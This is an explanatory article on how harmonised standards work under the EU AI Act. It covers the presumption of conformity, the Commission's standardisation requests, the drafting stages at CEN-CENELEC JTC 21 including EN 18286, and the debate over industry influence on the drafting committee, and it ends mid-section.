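# Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act and the delays at CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

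## How a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its most demanding rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in a use or product category that the legislators singled out, such as recruitment or medical devices. The Act states what these systems must achieve, but most of the technical detail is to come from harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission cites a standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity.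 The Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the Act on 14 October 2026. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because standards were missing.

### Requirements in the law, detail in standards

The rules for high-risk systems are in Chapter III of the Act. Section 2 covers the system itself and what its provider must do. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. They must manage the system's risks (Article 9), use training and test data of suitable quality (Article 10), draw up technical documentation (Article 11), build in logging (Article 12), give users the information they need (Article 13), make human oversight possible (Article 14), and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Section 3 covers the organisations behind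 the system. Article 17, in that section, requires the provider to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies, procedures and responsibilities for staying in compliance.

The AI Act deliberately does not specify how accurate a CV-screening tool must be or how to measure its accuracy. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, traces this way of legislating to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which legislators limit a law to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and machinery this way. Legislators do not have to amend the law each time the technology changes, and manufacturers may use a better method than the one in the standard if they can prove that the result meets the law.

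The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write the standards for AI. CENELEC specialises in electrotechnical standards. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of the 27 EU states and seven other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, whose experts join through their national bodies.

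### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a decision in which the Commission asks the standards bodies for specified standards by a set date. The bodies may decline. If they accept, the work goes to JTC 21 and its working groups. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the drafting proceeds. Drafters choose verbs according to what a user of the standard has to do: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. They also classify each clause as normative, meaning that it counts towards conformity, or informative. In the standards for the Act, Annex ZA matches the clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors"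 but do not draft, according to the Commission's FAQ on AI standards.

CEN and CENELEC then submit the draft, now marked prEN, to a public enquiry, in which their national members gather comments and vote. JTC 21 revises the draft in light of the comments, and the members normally hold a second, formal vote. If they approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a standard with the prefix EN, and each member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

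At this point anyone can buy the standard and follow it, but it has no special standing under the Act. The Commission still has to assess whether the text accurately reflects the legal requirements, and it publishes the reference in the Official Journal only if it is satisfied. EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management systems for AI providers, has now completed this process. The law firm CMS reported that the draft went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates the close of the final vote to 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. A company that built its quality management around EN 18286 in August 2026 was only following good practice at the time, but the same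 work gained legal weight when the Commission cited the standard in October, although the text had not changed.

### What the presumption does for a provider

Under Article 40(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, high-risk systems are presumed to meet the requirements if they conform to harmonised standards, "or parts thereof", whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the extent that those standards cover the requirements.

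The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on logging, for example, gives no presumption about training data. Within a standard, only the normative clauses listed in Annex ZA count, so a provider gains no legal benefit from following the recommendations. The presumption lasts only while the standard's reference stays on the published list, and the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, includes a warning to that effect.

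The presumption applies if the system meets the clauses, and the provider must be able to document that it does. It is not a certificate that someone issues. The Act does not oblige anyone to use a harmonised standard, and Annex ZA of the draft describes the standard as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the law.

The presumption of conformity changes what a provider has to prove when a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products already on sale, questions its system. A provider that used its own method has to show that the method satisfies the Act. It has to argue first about what "appropriate" accuracy or "suitable" oversight requires, and then about whether the system delivers it. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as defending a proprietary approach "line by line". A provider that followed a cited standard can skip the first argument and point to the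 clause and the records showing that it was met. The European Commission explains that the authority then bears the burden of disproving conformity.

The authority can still win in two ways. It can show that the provider did not meet the clause, in which case the presumption never arose, or it can accept that the provider met the clause and prove that the system still breaches the requirement. The second is much harder, which is why a harmonised standard is commercially valuable. How hard it is depends on the quality of Annex ZA, which maps the standard's clauses to the Act's provisions. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

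### Documents with less effect, or a different one

Much of the other guidance already available to providers resembles a harmonised standard. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, but certification to it gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. The Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. An international standard can become a harmonised standard if CEN and CENELEC adopt it in response to the Commission's request and the Commission then cites it. JTC 21 is taking this route for logging, with the draft prEN ISO/IEC 24970.

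Common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt itself, come closest to harmonised standards in legal effect. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 41*, it may adopt them only if two conditions are met. First, it must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, delivered something that departs from the request, or failed to address fundamental rights sufficiently. Second, the Official Journal must not contain a reference to a suitable standard, and none must be likely to appear within a reasonable period. In recital 121 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators describe common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution". The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

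Common specifications also carry a presumption of conformity under Article 41(3), although the Commission's published answers wrongly describe the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". Common specifications are less voluntary than harmonised standards, because a provider who departs from them must justify the alternative as at least equivalent. Ignoring a harmonised standard does not, as such, require any justification.

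Commission guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act. They can help a provider decide what to do, but following them does not shift the burden of proof. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is for developers of models such as those behind chatbots, who have their own duties in Chapter V of the Act. They may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This regulation is the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amending law that also postponed the high-risk rules.

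### A recruitment tool after October 2026

A hypothetical company sells software for ranking job applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announces the new standard, gives hiring as an example of high-risk use. The company adopts EN 18286 in full, so its procedures for design, testing, data handling, suppliers and incident reporting all follow the normative clauses. The table shows what the company can then claim, based on the enquiry draft's version of Annex ZA and its overview of the other standards in preparation.

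| Provision of the Act | Presumed met through EN 18286? | Condition, or standard in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1), quality management system | Yes | For point (g), only if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 11(1), first sentence: draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date | Yes | The rest of Article 11(1), on what the documentation must contain, is outside the annex |
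| Article 9, risk management | No | prEN 18228 |
| Article 10, data | No | prEN 18284, which builds on prEN 18283 on bias |
| Articles 12 to 14, logging, transparency, human oversight | No | prEN 18229-1 |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | No | prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18282 |

The draft's annex also listed Article 72, on monitoring systems after sale.

Suppose older applicants complain that the software ranks them low, and an authority investigates once the rules apply. It may ask whether the company has the systems and procedures for collecting, labelling and filtering data that Article 17(1)(f) requires. The company can answer with its records under the standard and rely on the presumption. The authority will surely also ask whether the training data adequately represented older applicants under Article 10, and whether the rankings are accurate under Article 15. The company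 has to make its case on both of these without the presumption.

Article 17(1)(g) makes the Article 9 risk management system part of the quality management system. Under Annex ZA, the presumption of conformity covers this part only if it complies with Article 9, and no cited standard yet helps to show that it does. So even for Article 17, the provision that EN 18286 was written for, a company must prove by its own means that its risk management system complies with Article 9.

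### Does the presumption reach Article 17 at all?

The table's first row is awkward because, for high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) lets EN 18286 give a presumption for only one sentence of Article 11, and nearly every row of the standard's Annex ZA has no legal effect. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request fits this narrow reading, since its fourth recital describes the presumption as covering "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15".

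Two things count against the narrow reading. First, the Commission cited a standard that deals almost entirely with Article 17, and the citation would have had almost no effect if the narrow reading were right. This is weak evidence, however, because the Commission cannot enlarge Article 40(1) by an implementing decision. The Digital Omnibus is stronger evidence because it comes from the legislators. They added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that directs the Commission to request standards that ease joint compliance with the Act and with EU product law. The subparagraph refers to a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in "Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3", which makes little sense unless a standard can give a presumption for Section 3. Yet the legislators left Article 40(1) unchanged when they amended Article 40.

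The broad reading is probably better, because it is the only one that gives both the new subparagraph and the citation of EN 18286 a purpose. But it relies on inferring from one paragraph what another leaves unsaid, and no court has ruled on the question, since the duty does not yet apply. If the narrow reading prevailed, a provider who followed EN 18286 would still have good evidence of compliance with Article 17 but would lose the shift in the burden of proof.

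### When skipping a standard changes the procedure

The recruitment company can ignore EN 18286 and every later standard without changing how it gets to market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers of systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control. No outside body takes part, whether or not the provider uses standards.

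Under Article 43(1), a provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments. The provider must use a notified body if it has not applied the standards or has applied them only in part, or if neither standards nor common specifications exist. It must also use one where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part. Under the procedure in *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance.

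Strictly speaking, the standards are still voluntary for such a provider, since a biometric system built on other methods can lawfully reach the market. But its provider needs an outside assessment that a competitor who follows the standards can avoid. This is defensible, because someone independent should look at the result where nobody has vetted the method in advance. It also means that a text written by private bodies determines which legal procedure a company faces. Some EU product laws similarly let a manufacturer who applies harmonised standards avoid third-party assessment. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, Article 43(3) keeps that option open only to manufacturers who have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2.

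Article 43(1) lacks the words "covering all requirements", which appear in Article 43(3). A provider of a biometric system might therefore argue that fully applying EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, entitles it to choose internal control. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because Article 43(1) concerns standards applied "in demonstrating the compliance" of the system with Section 2, and EN 18286 covers only one sentence of that section. Until the Commission cites standards for the rest of the section or adopts common specifications, the provider will probably need a notified body.

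## What the Commission requested and what the standards require

The Commission adopted its first standardisation request for the AI Act, M/593, on 22 May 2023, while the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the German version of decision C(2023)3215, gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. The request was to expire on 28 February 2026. The Commission wrote in the recitals that it might have to adjust the scope or the deadlines later.

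The Commission's request listed ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after sale) and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking a system against the law. Technical documentation, which Article 11 covers, is not listed separately because the Commission expects the other standards to cover it between them. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 claimed to cover only the first sentence of Article 11(1), so the drafters still have to cover the rest elsewhere.

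### The second request

On 23 June 2025 the Commission repealed the first decision and issued a new one, C(2025)3871, known as M/613. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls it an amendment of M/593, and in substance it is close to one, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) keeps the scope and the ten subjects. The Commission said it replaced the old decision because the detailed instructions had to match the final text of the Act, which had become law, and because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024.

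In 2023 the Commission requested "European standards" in support of a policy, whereas in 2025 it requested harmonised standards in support of a regulation and tied them to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. Each standard must specify which legal requirements it covers and which it leaves out. The 2025 decision also required CEN and CENELEC to report every three months instead of every six.

Article 1 of the decision sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the text, which is puzzling because Article 2 allowed CEN and CENELEC two months just to update their work programme. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of JTC 21 slides for a working party of national officials, gives the deadline as August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply. That may have been the working assumption, but the decision states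 31 August 2025 twice, for the standards and for the final report.

The expiry date now matters more in practice. The first request would have lapsed in February 2026, before CEN's members had finished voting on EN 18286. The second, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027. Every harmonised standard needs a request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace M/613 if any standards are unfinished by then.

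### The standards and their stages

JTC 21 split some subjects between standards and combined others. For example, two standards cover data, and one covers both transparency and human oversight. For every standard except EN 18286, the table gives the stage it had reached by a given date, taken from standards catalogues or the quality management draft. Some may have reached a later stage since.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Number | Stage |
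|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Working draft in October 2025; no published draft listed in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | No published draft listed in May 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | No published draft listed in May 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Published draft listed in May 2026 |
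| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | No published draft listed in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | No published draft listed in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Published draft, Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026 |

The entries for May 2026 come from iTeh Standards' *M/593*, a standards seller's list of the documents written under the request. At that time it had drafts on logging, quality management and the evaluation of computer vision. The cybersecurity draft followed, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The Slovenian edition of the quality management draft came out two months after that draft's public enquiry opened, so the cybersecurity draft had probably reached public enquiry by the middle of 2026.

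### Risk management: whose risk?

Companies already manage risk, but mostly risks to themselves, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Article 9 concerns risks to the people the system affects, so prEN 18228 has to define risk accordingly. The quality management standard took definitions from prEN 18228's drafters, so its October 2025 CEN enquiry draft shows how they defined risk.

In those definitions, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to health, interference with the fundamental rights of a person or group, or damage to property or the environment. It can be psychological, societal or economic as well as physical. Probability includes how exposed people are to a hazardous situation and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. Severity does not have to be expressed as a number. For fundamental rights, a provider has to consider the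 nature and strength of the harm, how many people and groups it reaches, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether the people at risk are under 18 or otherwise disproportionately exposed.

Suppose the hypothetical recruitment company's software ranks applicants over 55 below equally qualified younger ones. An ordinary corporate risk register might rate this harm as minor, since few applicants will ever find out, let alone sue. Under the draft definitions it is serious. The software interferes with the right not to suffer discrimination, and affects every older person who applies to any of the company's clients. Those applicants cannot avoid the harm because they don't know how the ranking works, and the harm is hard to reverse once someone else has the job.

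The provider then has to reduce the risk to a specified level and verify that its measures work. The draft suggests four ways to verify this for fundamental rights: consulting the people affected or organisations that represent them, testing under real-world conditions, having independent experts review the system, and consulting the bodies that enforce those rights. The suggestions are in a note and use the verb "can", so the note alone does not oblige a provider to use any of them.

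### Data quality and bias

The Commission's request requires standards on data that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 10. It adds nothing more specific, so what a provider has to measure and document follows from the article itself.

The provider must document where its data came from, how the data were labelled and cleaned, and what it assumes they represent. It must assess whether it has enough suitable data and identify any gaps. It must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

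Article 10 contains no numbers, but under the general part of the request the standards must include objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. So prEN 18284 and the bias standard, prEN 18283, have to turn "sufficiently representative" into something a provider can test and an authority can check. For the recruitment company, that could mean comparing the ages of people in the training data with those of actual applicants, and then comparing the software's errors across age groups.

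Whether a test finds bias can depend on the measure it uses. Suppose the historical data label 40 percent of younger applicants as qualified and 20 percent of older ones. Software that reproduced those labels perfectly would make no errors in either group, so a test of equal error rates would find no bias. The software would also select younger applicants at twice the rate of older ones, so a test of equal selection rates would find a large bias. Neither test shows whether past recruiters labelled older applicants fairly. A bias standard can require a provider to report both measures and investigate the labels. A standard that prescribes a single measure also sets a definition of fair treatment.

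Under the request, a standard may not be presented as covering a legal requirement if it relies on another standard to meet that requirement. Since prEN 18284 builds on prEN 18283, a provider will probably need to follow both to get a presumption of conformity with the whole of Article 10.

### Accuracy and robustness

The Commission was much more explicit about accuracy, which its request defined as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The Commission warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of outputs that are correct. If 5 of 100 applicants are suitable, software that rejects all 100 has a statistical accuracy of 95% but is useless for recruitment. A provider would need at least one further measure, such as the share of suitable applicants that the software finds, which is zero here.

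Under the request, prEN 18229-2 must require providers to select suitable metrics and levels, declare them, and reliably measure and validate them, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission set out this procedure but no threshold, and it did not ask for one that would apply to all high-risk systems. Such a threshold would make little sense, because the standard has to cover both tumour detection and CV screening. "Where justified", the standards must also establish metrics for particular kinds of system and provide for measuring accuracy against "suitably defined levels". The wording does not make clear whether the standard or the provider is to define these levels.

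The draft on computer vision is the closest to such a specific standard, and its scope, as iTeh Standards reproduces it, is also about method. It defines ways to evaluate the quality of a system's results, gives guidance on selecting and interpreting them, and sets requirements for implementing the metrics. The scope does not include a minimum score.

For robustness, the drafters have to cover Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also requires that systems that continue to learn after sale do not feed their own biased outputs back into their training unchecked. Bisconti and Galisai count stochastic behaviour and dependence on data among the reasons why AI is unusually hard to standardise. A language model may answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, so a single passed test is weak evidence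 of reliability. A useful standard therefore has to cover repeated runs and data that differ from the training set. The Commission also told the drafters to work from accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. This keeps untested metrics out of the standards, but because the field moves fast, the methods in them will tend to be old.

### What a quality management system has to contain

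In CEN's enquiry draft of EN 18286, "quality" means fulfilling regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, it also includes meeting customers' expectations.

The provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to its systems and decides which systems the quality management system covers. It then writes a compliance strategy. For each essential requirement, such as data governance or human oversight, it chooses a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard or its own technical solution. The drafters give the example of a maker of fall detectors that relies on its own method, derived from a detailed risk assessment. Because providers have this choice, EN 18286 could come out before the standards it is supposed to work with. The drafters note that the essential requirements allow conformity assessment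 "even in the absence of harmonized standards".

Top management has to adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities, and the provider must supply resources and competent staff. The draft also requires processes for design and development, verification and validation, data management and product documentation. After release, the provider has to control its suppliers, manage changes to the system, monitor how it performs in use, report serious incidents and correct failures to meet the requirements. Periodic reviews check whether these measures are working. An annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is informative only.

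Two clauses deal with risk. Clause 6.1 covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, such as a key process having no owner. Clause 8.1 comes under product realisation, the part of the draft about the AI system itself. A provider that addresses clause 6.1 well has not yet shown anything about risks to the older applicants.

### Why the international standards did not suffice

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, although adopting it would have saved a good deal of drafting. In its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards, the Commission cited "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in how they understand risk and in what their management systems are for.

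ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, a definition that an organisation can apply to its own objectives. A company can follow such a standard well, control every threat to its business, and still sell software that harms people who are not its customers. The finding seems right on this point, and a short European annex would not have fixed the problem, because the definition of risk determines which risks every later process covers.

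The Commission's 2023 request allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt international standards if the results were fully in line with European values. Under the 2025 request, harmonised standards should not be based on international standards unless those are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions. The logging standard is an ISO/IEC text. The quality management draft takes "audit", "competence" and "corrective action" from ISO's common template for management standards, and "machine learning model" from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology. It takes "hazard" and "risk control" from ISO/IEC guides on product safety. But the drafters replaced the terms that determine whom the system protects.

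### The review of February 2025

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards at once. It can normally use outside consultants to assess standards, but for the AI Act it decided to rely on its own staff. According to the Commission, about a dozen officials took part, from its digital directorate, which includes the AI Office, and from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service.

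They used the checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the consultants. Under that checklist, a standard should be coherent with EU legislation and should neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably. It should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources.

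The main faults the officials found were in the level of detail of the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the individual standards, and the fit between standards, which matters because a provider has to combine several to cover a single system. The Commission did not publish which drafts had which faults, so it is hard to judge how far any of them was from being usable. The drafters had some notice of what the Commission wanted, since *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, 2024) had described the expected characteristics four months earlier.

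JTC 21 is preparing TR 18347, an overview of how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes TR 18347 as purely informative, with no presumption of conformity. The document may help readers navigate the standards, but it cannot fill a gap between two of them.

The last item on the checklist suits toys and machinery better than it suits Article 17. A quality management system consists largely of requirements on the company, and the enquiry draft of EN 18286 has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission cited the standard anyway, so it evidently does not apply that criterion strictly.

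### Can anyone standardise fundamental rights?

Under the checklist, a standard should also leave no room for arbitrary choices and should not interpret the law. These two items are harder to reconcile. Drafters can satisfy both when they specify the format of a log file. But a precise rule on what level of accuracy is "appropriate" interprets the law, and without one the provider has to choose the level.

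Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that this departs from the principle behind EU product law, under which legislators are supposed to make the political decisions and leave only technical ones to the standards bodies. The law on watercraft, for example, sets the maximum noise in decibels. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from a facial recognition system without setting a limit on how many innocent people it may wrongly flag. Galvagna concluded that this decision passes to standards bodies, which seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make it, or to companies if the standards bodies avoid it. Galvagna interviewed only a few experts, and the Act was still a proposal at the time, but legislators kept the phrase in the final text.

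The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) said that some participants in standards bodies have business models that may not serve the public interest. The European Ombudsman considers that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting rights, as well as technical choices.

A standard can arguably avoid making the value judgement by fixing a procedure for finding out whom a system harms, how badly and how often, and leaving the question of what is acceptable to the law. The drafts mostly take this approach, giving severity factors instead of a severity score and rules for choosing metrics instead of a pass mark. It also suits the way fundamental rights work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on most rights, so a court that finds an interference still has to ask whether it was justified. A standard can require a provider to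 identify the interference and record its extent, but no checklist can establish in advance, for every use, whether the interference is justified.

Galvagna expected JTC 21 to produce standards like these, focused on procedure and documentation, and thought they would be insufficient. Galvagna proposed that the Commission adopt common specifications for what the standards leave open, or that a benchmarking institute develop more substantive standards.

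The presumption of conformity weakens this reply. If the Commission cites prEN 18229-2 as covering Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, authorities must presume that a provider who followed the procedure has reached such a level, whatever level it picked, until they prove otherwise. In practice, the provider would have made the value judgement. If the standard claims to cover only Article 15(3), which requires the instructions for use to declare accuracy levels and metrics, the judgement stays with authorities and courts, but providers get less certainty.

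The request supports both readings. The Commission tied the accuracy specifications to Article 15(3), but it also wants them to ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy". The narrower claim is easier to defend for any standard without thresholds, because a provider that follows the procedure has probably measured accuracy properly, but its system may still not be accurate enough for the people it affects.

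## Who writes the standards and who checks them

Legislators left others to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and the drafters in JTC 21 do part of that work. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis of the Commission's proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. If they are right, it matters who the drafters are, and critics say that industry dominates the drafting.

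"Dominate" could mean that companies hold most of the seats, control the votes, lead the working groups, or can pay people to attend more meetings than anyone else. These don't always occur together, since a company may have five experts in a meeting and no vote on the finished draft.

### How an expert joins

Most experts enter JTC 21 through a national standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, explains the procedure in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. An organisation pays its national body's membership fee and then asks to join the national delegation. A company with branches in several countries can do this in each of them.

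The experts write the text in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. According to Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. In meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

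JTC 21 also admits partner organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers at European level. The EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012, provides for such organisations. The committee has liaison organisations too, such as the children's rights group 5Rights.

### Two counts of the seats

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched for them online, mainly on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who said they were involved and sorted them by employer. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the groups Corporate Europe Observatory reported from the total.

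| Group | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the experts counted. The count gives less support to the narrower charge that Big Tech dominates. Nearly a quarter of the corporate experts, about 13 people, worked for US companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. Civil society had about the same number of experts. More than half of the corporate experts came from European companies.

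The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, written in January 2025, said that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts and that nobody yet had official figures on whom they represented.

A year later, by contrast, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21. The committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent.

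The committee is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. More likely, the two counts classify consultants differently. Suppose all 143 people in the table, and nobody else, had answered the questionnaire. Academia, civil society and "everyone else" would make up 65 of them, or 45 percent, even if nobody in "everyone else" represented a business. For independents to exceed half, at least seven of the 24 consultants would have to count as independent. If all 24 did, the share could reach 62 percent.

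A self-employed consultant might honestly tick "independent", but Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and their firms may be working for companies with a stake in the text. Without knowing the firms' clients, nobody can say whether to count these people as independent.

Both counts are also incomplete. If JTC 21 had 200 experts, Corporate Europe Observatory found at most 72 percent of them, and consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. If none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the 55 percent would fall to 39. The questionnaire may be skewed the other way, because a trade union representative chairs the task group that ran it and experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to reply. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the results are on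 a members-only platform. ETUC had promised in June, in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), to feature them in a later issue.

So company employees are probably the largest group but not a majority. Whether business has a majority depends on how the consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory's count is stronger evidence than the Commission's "more than half" because outsiders can at least see how the count was made.

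### Votes, posts and time

Only the national members of CEN and CENELEC vote on a draft standard, so Microsoft, consumer organisations and the Commission's observers have no vote. Companies can still try to influence the national bodies by taking part in them. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to do this in countries where the corporations have no office. This may well happen, but the sources are anonymous and the allegation includes no figures. A count of experts also cannot show how any national body decided its vote.

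The charge of dominance looks weakest for leadership posts. Small Business Standards (SBS), the EU-funded organisation for small firms, leads Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286 and is responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, recently supplied a co-chair. But SBS represents businesses, and a small recruitment software company may want light requirements as much as a large one does.

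James Davenport, of the University of Bath, leads Working Group 3, on engineering. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explained why the data standard would not cover Article 10(5), which lets providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias under strict conditions. One reason was that the committee lacked specific knowledge, and Davenport said help would be welcome.

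Large companies' clearest advantage is time. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such companies typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can. The committee's plenary in Stavanger in May 2025 lasted four days and drew over 160 participants, and the working groups do most of the work between plenaries.

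The EU helps fund the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standard-setting. On average, the European Commission gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS has received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their work on standards, of which AI is one part. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS seems mostly to monitor, according to the Commission. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part.

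ANEC has also tried to influence the votes. According to ETUC, it used money from a private fund to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and began preparing them to join the national committees that follow JTC 21. That seems a sensible use of a small budget, since experts can affect a vote by persuading a national committee but not by speaking only in Brussels.

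Still, most of the experts whom Galvagna interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023 saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system listed as obstacles the length and cost of the process, the way standards bodies govern themselves and a lack of skills. The EU-funded organisations also told the evaluators that patchy participation at national level weakens them at European level.

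According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers. JTC 21 does not publish the papers that show which of their proposals the working group accepted, so it is hard to judge from outside how much they have achieved.

### Is the process legitimate?

Corporate Europe Observatory's case against the process does not depend on the exact share of seats. It runs roughly as follows:

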